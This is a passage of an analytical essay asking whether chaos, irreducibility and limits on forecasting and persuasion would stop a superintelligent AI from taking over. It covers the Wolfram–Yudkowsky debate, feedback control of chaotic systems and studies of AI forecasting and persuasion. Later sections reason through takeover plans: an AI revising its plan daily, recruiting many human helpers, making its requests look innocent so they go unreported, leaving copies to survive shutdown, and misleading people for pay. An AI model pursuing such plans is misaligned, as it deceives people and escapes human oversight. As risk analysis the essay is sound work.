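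But a simulated Einstein would only need thoughts of the same quality as the real one's, not the same thoughts, much as a good climate model produces realistic storms that never happened. Chaos would prevent this only if the brain's statistics were also unpredictable, and AI Impacts makes no strong claim about that. In any case, developers built today's leading AI systems without copying anyone's brain, so the difficulty of copying one is weak evidence about whether AI can surpass people.

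### Computational irreducibility

Chaos makes forecasts fail because the data are imperfect. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argues that even perfect data would not be enough to forecast many systems. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its outcome is to run it step by step.

His favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. The first row has a single black cell among white ones, and the rule determines each new row from the one above it. Under one simple rule, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour was black. The black patch grows by one cell on each side at every step, so anyone can tell without drawing it that after a million steps the row will have 2,000,001 black cells.

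Another rule, which Wolfram calls Rule 30, is only slightly more complicated. A cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. The starting row and the rule are known exactly, so there is no measurement error, but Wolfram believes that nobody can find the millionth entry without doing about as much work as the automaton does. This was a conjecture in 2019, when he offered a prize for settling it.

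Wolfram's general case rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) explains as the idea that all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equivalent in the kinds of computation they can do. If so, a brain or an AI has no advantage in principle over a storm or a row of cells. Wolfram says in *Can AI Solve Science?* that a predictor would have to be "infinitely smarter" than such a system to jump ahead of it. The principle is a broad hypothesis about nature, not a theorem, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved the related result that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

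Some systems do allow shortcuts. The blogger Malcolm Pollack explains in *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity* that a formula gives the position of a planet and its moon at any future time, provided no third body disturbs them. He reports that Wolfram, in a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, said that even a superintelligence could not overcome the lack of such formulas for other systems. Pollack adds that in practice this may make very little difference to AI's effect on human life.

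There are two reasons to think he may be right. An irreducible process has no shortcut, but a faster computer can still run through the same steps sooner. A laptop can compute thousands of rows of Rule 30 before a person with squared paper has finished the tenth, so it can predict that person's drawing perfectly. No computer inside the world could simulate all of it faster than it happens, so an AI could not predict the whole world this way, but it could predict a small part that it understood well.

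Irreducible systems also contain what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, features that one can predict without running the whole process. In Rule 30, for example, the leftmost cell of the growing pattern is always black. Wolfram holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many such pockets, and that scientific and technological progress consists largely of finding them. If so, an AI could outdo people by finding more of them. Irreducibility means that nobody can predict everything, but we can't use it to estimate how many of these pockets people have missed.

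### Wolfram's debate with Yudkowsky

In November 2024, Wolfram and Yudkowsky talked for more than four hours about whether AI threatens humanity, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (*Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, 2024). Wolfram returned repeatedly to irreducibility. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), he also said that he has long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter too. People have always lived among processes they cannot outthink, such as storms, but storms do not pursue goals. Wolfram and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether an AI would.

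*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by a listener who shares Yudkowsky's fears, describes a shift in Wolfram's position. By this account, Wolfram began by asking what it means for a machine to want anything, but came to accept that accidents of training would probably leave an AI with at least one goal that nobody intended. Accepting this concedes much of the premise that an AI's goals may conflict with human ones.

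Wolfram did not accept that such goals would be deadly. The listener thought he pictured the possible goals as like the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which finds some place in nature. Near the end he told Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, because their intuitions differed. But another of his remarks helped Yudkowsky's case. *AI #90: The Wall* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces notes that the X user Tenobrus took during the debate. In those notes, Wolfram says that if people simply let computation run, most of what it does will not interest them, as in nature. Yudkowsky fears exactly this, a powerful process that produces things of no value to people.

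Yudkowsky seems to have conceded less. When Wolfram pressed him for an exact extinction scenario, he would not commit to a timeline and, according to the same notes, said the dangerous model might be GPT-7 or GPT-14. He later called the exchange a fine conversation that had let him explain what it means to say that a system is trying to reach a goal. He added that he would also like to talk with a scientist who already accepted that the possible death of everyone on Earth was a pressing question.

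One commenter on the *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* post suspected that irreducibility made no difference to Yudkowsky's argument. This is largely correct, because the argument requires predicting only how a conflict would end, not the steps along the way. Everyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a beginner, even though hardly anyone can predict its moves. In Wolfram's terms, the result is a pocket of reducibility. Wolfram could still reply that the future of humanity is far less like a chess game than Yudkowsky supposes.

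### Could people predict the AI?

Irreducibility also limits what people can know about an AI. Wolfram argued in 2023 that if the behaviour of an AI or its surroundings is irreducible, no rules can guarantee that the AI will "never do anything bad". People who looked inside the system would see a few of its steps but might find no simple explanation of why it acted as it did. Engineers can still prove that some programs have particular properties. But in his view, the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build a system that is not irreducible, and such a system cannot use the full power of computation.

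Wolfram thought that ChatGPT was doing mostly "quite shallow" computation, because data passed through its network only once for each piece of text it produced. He suspected that it could in principle carry out any computation by feeding its own text back in, though only in a very long-winded way. Developers have since trained models to use this kind of feedback by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so any reassurance that ChatGPT's shallowness offered is now weaker.

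People also have trouble predicting how capable future systems will be. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, uncertainty widens so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. If the effective computing power behind AI grew eightfold a year instead of tenfold, the total after ten years would be about a ninth as large.

Unpredictability may hurt people more than it hurts the AI. An AI that could not foresee its opponents' every move could still choose a plan that allowed for surprises. Its developers could do the same if they could notice and correct its mistakes in time. But if a single failure could be fatal, they would need a guarantee, and Wolfram thinks they cannot have one.

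## Can events be controlled without being predicted?

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent does not need a long forecast if it can keep measuring what happens and correcting its course. Engineers call this feedback control. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright all day by steering into each lean as she feels it. She has to predict only the next second or so, though nobody could work out at the start of the ride every movement of the handlebars that the next hour will require.

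Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, contrast feedback control with open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the system's state. They show that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best open-loop strategy could remove. A takeover plan that ran for years without a surprise, like one Laplace's intellect might have written, would be open-loop. Chaos is very damaging to such plans because errors grow exponentially and nothing corrects them.

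The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can adjust along the way. The American Economic Association's summary of their work, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of a farmer who chooses a crop in spring, cannot change it two months later, and so needs a reliable forecast for the whole season. A government adapting to climate change, by contrast, can revise its plans as new forecasts arrive. In Millner and Heyen's model, accurate short-range forecasts are worth much more than long-range ones when adjustment costs are low, and sometimes even when they are high. How badly chaos would hamper an AI therefore depends on whether it can revise its plan as new forecasts arrive.

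### Steadying a chaotic system

Every correction to a chaotic system is slightly wrong, and the new error grows. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that chaos therefore could not be controlled by feedback either. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann had promised, "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." Dyson replied in lectures in 1985 that von Neumann was mistaken, because a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, describe Dyson's position as the traditional wisdom until 1990.

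That year, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) published a method for doing what Dyson had thought impossible. Their paper, *Controlling Chaos*, relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, which are cycles it would repeat for ever if it landed exactly on one. The system never stays on one because the orbits are unstable, but it eventually passes close to every one of them.

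The experimenter first records the system for a while, finds some of these orbits and picks the most useful. She also measures how the orbit shifts when she slightly changes a setting, such as a voltage. She then waits until the system happens to come near the chosen orbit, and changes the setting just enough that its next pass falls on a path leading towards the orbit. She repeats this on every pass. She can get everything she needs from measurements, without knowing the equations that govern the system.

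Ott and his colleagues even saw chaos as an advantage, because small nudges can hold a chaotic system in any of many different cycles but change a regular system's behaviour only slightly. Experimenters soon confirmed that the method works. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) lists successes with a metal ribbon in a magnetic field, lasers, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart.

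### A worked example

The logistic map, a standard toy model of a population, shows why this works. Let x be the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and let r set how fast it grows. The next value is

x' = r·x·(1 − x)

At r = 3.9 the sequence is chaotic. It has a fixed point at 1 − 1/r, or 0.7436, so a population of exactly that size would never change. If x differs from the fixed point by a small error e, a little algebra gives the next error:

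e' = −1.9·e − 3.9·e²

The second term hardly matters while e is small, so each step multiplies the error by about −1.9. The population overshoots, then undershoots by nearly twice as much, and so on.

Suppose a controller can adjust r a little before each step. Raising r by Δ raises the next value by x(1 − x)·Δ, which is about 0.19·Δ near the fixed point. To cancel the next step's error of −1.9·e, where e is the current error, the controller needs Δ = 1.9·e/0.19, or about 10·e. If x is 0.001 too high, the controller raises r from 3.9 to 3.91 for one step.

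| Step | Error if left alone | Error with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | −0.0019 | −0.000009 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | less than a billionth |
| 4 | 0.013 | practically zero |
| 6 | 0.045 | practically zero |
| 7 | −0.094 | practically zero |
| 8 | 0.144 | practically zero |

The right-hand column assumes perfect measurements, which no real controller has. If the controller instead misjudges x by up to 0.0001 at each step, its correction leaves an error of up to about 0.0002. Because it measures again at the next step, these errors don't accumulate, and x stays within about 0.0002 of the fixed point for as long as the controller keeps working. A forecaster who measured x once with the same precision, and then only watched, would be wrong by more than 0.1 after about eleven steps.

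The controller doesn't need much information either. According to *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020), the minimum data rate for holding a system at an unstable point depends on how fast errors grow there. Here it is log₂(1.9), or 0.93 bits per step, slightly less than one yes-or-no answer. *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy* (Hagihara and Nair, 2012) gives the general principle that a controller can keep a system within bounds essentially only if its data link carries information faster than the system generates it. Each unstable direction in a system adds to the required rate.

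The smaller the nudges, the longer the controller has to wait before it can act. If it may change r by no more than 0.01, it can cancel errors only up to 0.001, so it has to wait until x enters a window 0.002 wide. If x visited all values between 0 and 1 equally often, that would take 500 steps on average. With nudges a tenth as large, it would take 5,000. Boccaletti and colleagues describe targeting methods, which steer the system towards the window and can cut the wait by orders of magnitude. Ott and colleagues found that rare large shocks knock the system off its orbit, after which it moves chaotically until the controller can catch it again. The method fails if such shocks are frequent.

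### Speed, precision and force

Heninger's pinball calculation proved a limit on predicting a ball that nobody touches. He concluded that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that does consistently well. Several readers objected in the comments that this doesn't follow, and they were right, because a player's skill lies in hitting the ball.

One of these critics added that faster control, better prediction and more powerful intervention can substitute for one another. This holds in the logistic map. If a controller measures and corrects only at every tenth step, the error grows by a factor of 1.9 in each of the nine steps between, so its measurements must be over 300 times finer to do as well as a controller that corrects at every step. More powerful intervention can also make up for slower control. A controller that can change r by ten times as much can cancel an error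 ten times as large, so it can wait between three and four more steps before acting.

Fast machines can therefore control some events with little prediction. Researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors without predicting in advance what people will choose. A high-speed camera detects which shape the human hand is starting to form, and the robot plays the winning one within milliseconds. Fusion researchers use control systems that are fast but not especially sophisticated to confine plasma that would otherwise escape almost at once.

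Speed therefore matters more to the extinction argument than it might seem from the debate about omniscience. If an AI thought 10,000 times faster than people, as MIRI imagines, it could react to events before anyone else had understood them. But a feedback loop is only as fast as its slowest part. An AI waiting for a factory to deliver a component, or for a committee to vote, would get its next measurement no sooner than a person would.

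An agent may also be able to change the system instead of working within it. *Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists dozens of ways to get a record score without playing well, such as moving the ball with magnets, reprogramming the machine, bribing its owner or forging a photograph. Chaos in the ball's motion doesn't prevent any of them. Some of these tricks only produce the appearance of a high score, and in real life many people would check. Still, the list is a good reason not to infer what an agent can achieve from the difficulty of one method.

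### Does the argument from chaos prove too much?

Critics also point out that the argument from chaos applies to people as well as machines, and would show that people are powerless. If planning requires prediction, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, then nobody can plan very far. Yet people can predict the weather for only a week or two, and they still grow enough food for billions and fly safely through turbulent air.

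To make the argument apply to a superintelligence but not to people, its supporters would have to add that people have already found almost all the regularities in the world. That is hard to believe, since it would imply that science and technology are nearly finished.

The objection succeeds against the view that chaos makes great power impossible. It is less effective against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some tasks leave little room to outperform people and accept that many others leave ample room. It also doesn't show how much useful regularity remains to be found. Critics are right that there is no principled reason to expect little, but it doesn't follow from that alone that there is enough for a takeover.

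### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the contrast between Stockfish's unpredictable moves and its predictable victory to AI in the real world. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is for observers to foresee its actions, and the surer they can be that it will achieve its goal.

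Someone can be sure of the result of a chess game without knowing any of the moves that will lead to it. This is possible because the rules fix the consequences of each position, but no player can work them all out. When a much stronger player makes a baffling move, the sensible conclusion is that the move is good for a reason one has missed.

Stockfish is also a good example of feedback. After each reply it searches again from the new position, rather than calculating the whole game at the start. It often fails to guess what a weak opponent will do. It couldn't predict the moves of a beginner who played at random, but it would still win.

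The argument answers the claim that a takeover is impossible because nobody can describe it in advance, but it is weaker as evidence that a takeover would succeed. People trust Stockfish to win because they have seen it win a huge number of games, and there is no comparable record of AIs taking over countries. Chess players also start with equal forces and can see the whole board. Stockfish would lose if it started with a large enough handicap in pieces. The prediction that an AI would win depends on the assumption that it is far better at the contest in question and starts from a position where skill can decide the result.

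### What feedback requires

A controller needs sensors, some means of acting, and uninterrupted access to the system. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one participant accepted that chaotic systems can be steered but added that control ends as soon as the controller loses its connection. If human minds are chaotic in this way, the participant suggested, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free someone from an AI's influence. That is optimistic, since people keep some beliefs for life without any reinforcement, but the general point is sound. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can influence a little by seeding clouds but could control only by readjusting the inputs every day.

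The successes in the laboratory also involved fairly simple systems. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered the control of patterns in systems that extend through space, such as turbulent fluids, an open question. Von Neumann's slogan has come true for lasers and metal ribbons, but nobody can yet steer a hurricane. Economies and armies are messier still, and their rules change as people learn. An experimenter who spends a week finding out how a laser responds to a nudge can expect the same response the week after, whereas people who notice that someone is manipulating them respond differently the next time.

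Opponents are a bigger problem than complexity. Suppose a second controller can change r in the logistic map by as much as the first, and sees each nudge in time to cancel it. The error then grows as though nobody were steering. The second controller doesn't need a better model of the map, or any goal beyond spoiling the first controller's work. Another participant in the same discussion concluded more generally that much less intelligent opponents with tighter feedback loops can undo an agent's interventions, unless the agent can disable them first. Opponents can also base their decisions on random numbers, which no amount of intelligence can anticipate.

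This helps people most against an AI that must hold a complicated situation steady for a long time. It helps less against an AI whose goal is only to cause disruption, because knocking an unstable system off course is easier than keeping it on course. People can cancel an AI's moves only if they notice them.

### Which takeover plans does chaos rule out?

The story of the changed tone of voice and the tiny factories fails because the AI acts only once, and every later step has to happen exactly as predicted, with nobody there to correct errors. The same is true of any plan that an AI must start and then leave alone for longer than its prediction horizon, if success depends on the details. An AI that its operators shut down partway through a plan would be in this position, unless it had left behind copies or human helpers who could keep correcting errors.

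Chaos doesn't rule out a plan that an AI can revise every day. Such an AI could collect money, access and allies over months or years, drop whatever failed and build on whatever worked. It would not have to know in January which official would help it in June. A quick attack could also succeed if it was over before small errors in prediction had time to grow. And some plans don't depend on the details at all, such as bringing enough troops to win a battle in any weather.

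A secret plan that ends in one decisive stroke is harder to judge. The AI could use feedback while preparing, but each measurement and correction would give people another chance to notice and respond. Like the farmer who cannot change the crop after planting, the AI would get only one try at the final stroke. It might rehearse parts of it and allow generous margins for error, as engineers do for a rocket launch, but it could not rehearse how the whole world would react.

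## How much does intelligence help in forecasting and persuading people?

An AI that revised its takeover plan every day would still have to guess what governments, companies and individuals would do, and would probably need help from some of them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

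They accept that computers far surpass people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real-world tasks. They expect forecasting and persuasion to have a high irreducible error, meaning error that no forecaster could remove with the available information. They believe that people already perform close to that limit.

### Irreducible error

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate has a chance q of winning. Someone who forecasts p can then expect this score:

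expected error = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Skill can reduce the second term, the forecaster's own mistake, to zero, but the first term can't be reduced. If q is 70%, a perfect forecaster can expect an error of 0.21, and someone who says 60% can expect 0.22.

But nobody can observe q, so an average error of 0.21 could come from either perfect forecasts of events that really are 70–30 or mediocre forecasts of events that a better forecaster could have predicted with confidence.

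Irreducible error also depends on what information is available. An AI that read every local newspaper in every language, or the candidates' stolen emails, would face less of it than a professional with a search engine. So people could make nearly perfect use of what they know and still forecast less accurately than an AI that knows more.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they may have mistaken a limit on human prediction for a limit on all prediction. Human efforts to predict the shapes of proteins levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good reason not to assume that a human plateau is final. But accurate prediction was possible in this case because a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, whereas today's facts may determine next year's election result much less.

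Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25, where 0 is perfect. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets improve on this by only 0.04 in sports, but professional forecasters on the website Metaculus improve on it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. That leaves the professionals with an error of about 0.12, so even a perfect forecaster would improve on them by slightly less than they improve on always answering 50%. The two sides disagree about how much of the remaining 0.12 is irreducible.

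### Bots against professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has tested professional forecasters against bots, which are programs that use language models to search for news, reason about a question and produce a probability. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots based only on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions would not help a bot get selected. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

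The score for each yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots give a bill a 70% chance of passing and the professionals give it 80%. If it passes, the bots score −13, where zero is a tie. If it fails, the bots score +41, because they put 30% on failure and the professionals only 20%. If the true chance of passing is 80%, the bots average −2.6, so over many questions the team with the more accurate probabilities should win.

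*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season in which the two teams met. The last column converts each score into the typical difference between the probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
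| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

In about a year, the professionals' lead fell from 20 points to a quarter of a point. The questions and bots change each season, so the table shows the trend only roughly, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The latest result is a statistical tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

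Bots have also risen quickly in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot Metaculus built on Google's Gemini finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025. In spring 2026, a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of a bot winning the summer contest at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August, with that contest still under way, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The contest has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. De Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people. He now considers them close to the best human forecasters, though he also works with Preseen.

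A third, more contentious test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who had the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' results were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions.

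Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, it says it has not found language models to equal superforecasters in its client work, though it calls the sample small. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with each one. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark clearly beat the prices they were given, and that 442 did worse. The superforecasters did not clearly beat the prices either. If it is that hard to improve on the market price, those questions are a poor test of who has better judgement. Good Judgment adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and data series, where machines have an advantage.

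### Is human accuracy near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much *better* at forecasting than trained people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says this prediction is already on its way to being false. That goes too far, because a tie is consistent with the prediction. But a tie is also what we would see if bots were in the middle of overtaking people.

Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, says he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction and calls it "a great test case". If bots reach the level of the best people and then stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research as well. If bots keep improving beyond that level, he thinks we should worry that AI will also surpass the best people at other skills. He expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. The change between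 spring and summer 2026 was too small to count as evidence for either outcome.

A clear win for the bots would be more informative than a plateau at the human level. Irreducible error limits everyone with the same information, so a bot that consistently beat the best people using the same sources would show that those people had not reached the limit. If bots stalled at the human level, the cause might be that they learn from human writing and rely on human forecasts and market prices. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, since they are not sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

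Even if AI forecasts are no more accurate than human ones, they are far cheaper. Alexander asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, and the forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A human superforecaster gave a similar answer, 5–10%, but Alexander notes that commissioning a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An AI trying to take over could forecast the reactions of thousands of officials and companies every day, which no human conspiracy could afford. Its opponents could buy the same forecasts, but they would need to know what to ask.

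### Long-term strategy

These contests mostly concern events a few months away at most, but a takeover might take years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence matters less over long periods. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has tried it, as with a ten-year plan for a company. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. The all-AI firm's only extra advantage would be in strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect unpredictable events to ruin any plan too elaborate for people to follow.

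Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, where the average is about 5. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, lawyers and judges 6.8, members of parliament 6.4, and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

By that standard intelligence isn't the key to medicine either, since a score of 7.4 puts the average doctor only in about the top eighth. Chief executives' average scores rise with firm size, from 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 at those with 25 to 249 and 6.7 at those with 250 or more, which is almost the same as lawyers. On Barak and Edelman's theory the scores should fall as firms grow, since running a larger company presumably involves longer plans and more people. The professions would also differ even if intelligence helped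 equally in all of them, because medical schools choose students largely by their academic results and voters don't choose mayors that way.

AI Impacts doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion and suggests that the marginal return to intelligence, the benefit from each further gain, falls in chaotic situations. If leaders also need charisma, companies may sensibly accept a somewhat less intelligent candidate who has more of it. AI Impacts adds that people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. Falling marginal returns seem the better explanation of the Swedish data, but those data come from people of fairly similar ability, so we can't tell from them what a much larger gap would do.

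Barak and Edelman's second reason for doubt concerns training. If a system receives a reward only after a long series of actions, and each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, it will rarely receive any reward to learn from. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only 0.004% get through 1,000. They noted that reinforcement learning had so far had little success outside games and similarly simple settings. It has since succeeded in coding and mathematics, but that is still far short of learning a strategy that takes years to produce results, for which developers can't run millions of practice attempts.

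### Changing opinions

Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. But a dog will often drop the bone for a piece of steak, and working out what someone would accept in exchange takes intelligence.

There is now good experimental evidence on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of the models, which tried to change their minds.

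Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start, which are large shifts for a chat of around ten minutes. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

Greater general capability helped less than one might expect. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue, especially to use plenty of facts, added up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The models persuaded people mainly by producing a lot of relevant information quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.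 This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since cleverer models don't seem to be finding secret weaknesses in each listener.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. So AI may already be better than typical people at changing opinions, though not necessarily better than skilled campaigners.

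Participants in laboratory studies of persuasion have also agreed to listen. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* reviews the evidence from the 2024 elections and argues that fears about AI's influence on them were overblown, partly because campaigns struggle even to reach the people they want to persuade.

### Getting people to act

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about actions that require people to sacrifice something, and they complain that most tests of AI persuasion ask people to give up little or nothing. In one evaluation they discuss, researchers asked some participants only whether they believed a claim, and asked others to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do of their own accord. Neither task tests whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous. In an interview with the digital rights group EFF, Narayanan doubted that any "magic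 piece of text" could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

An average shift in opinion is little help in predicting what any one person will do. A ten-point average shift could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a tenth of the participants moved a hundred points and the rest didn't move. And a laboratory technician who comes to agree more with an AI about immigration is no more likely to send it a pathogen.

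Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing persuasion with money at stake in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader argued for a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people more often than human persuaders did, even though the humans were paid for succeeding. People who followed it to wrong answers lost money, but they didn't know the answers were wrong. Misleading people this way is easier than getting them to knowingly harm themselves, but it may be enough for a takeover, because a helper who thinks he is doing an ordinary paid job doesn't have to knowingly act against his interests.

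*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. Nobody can tell from these cases how much the AI contributed, and they come from a vast number of users. They are therefore poor evidence that an AI could make a particular person act, though they are better evidence that a few people among very many may do something extreme after talking to one.

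An AI that can talk to millions of people may need only those few. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If an AI's attempts to recruit a human helper succeed one time in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give it a 63% chance of finding at least one helper, and 5,000 give it more than 99%. Fraudsters already rely on making many attempts, and most of them aren't exceptionally persuasive.

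But someone may report a failed attempt. If each attempt has probability s of succeeding and probability r of being reported, the chance that the AI succeeds before it is reported is s/(s + r). With one success in a thousand attempts and one report in a hundred, that chance is about 9%. The AI would do better if it made its requests look innocent, or if the authorities ignored reports, as they often do with online fraud.

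Being able to approach many people also helps an AI only where many of them could do the job. Almost anyone can rent a server, open a bank account or collect a parcel, but very few people can launch a nuclear weapon or open a particular high-security laboratory. An AI that needed one of those few would have to persuade a specific person with training and colleagues to consult. AI Impacts suggests using the most effective brainwashing people have achieved as a guide to how far such persuasion can go. It had not done this, but it finds it plausible that the limit is fairly low.

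## Can an AI learn by thought alone, or must it experiment?

MIRI expects a superintelligence to win through better technology, which it would first have to invent. If an AI could invent it by thought alone, the work might take days and leave little for people to notice. If it had to build prototypes, grow cells and wait for results, it would need equipment and much more time.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the belief that a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding back progress. He was criticising people who expected a superintelligent machine to end ageing soon after someone switched it on. He argued that nobody could work out how the body functions by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because much of the necessary information isn't in the papers. Someone has to collect it from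 cells, animals and people, which age at their own pace.

An AI might simulate the cells instead. Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. He added that people then have to check the simulation against the real process, which they can do only at the speed that process runs.

Pinker raised the same objection in his 2026 letter. Alexander's reply that AI models keep getting more intelligent doesn't settle it, since a more intelligent model could still lack the observations it needs. But hardly anyone in the debate thinks an AI could learn about the world without observing it at all. The disagreement is about how many observations it would need, and how many of them humans have already made.

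### The alien message

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent AI would need very few observations. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person on Earth has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a binary code. After six or seven weeks the signal has delivered a picture of about four million bits, and ten years later a second one begins. Physicists work out that the pictures show objects in a space of five dimensions, and guess the laws by which the objects move. They have to make a major correction to their theory after the third picture, but by the fifth they can predict what arrives. The senders are dim, slow creatures who are probably running the humans' universe as a simulation.

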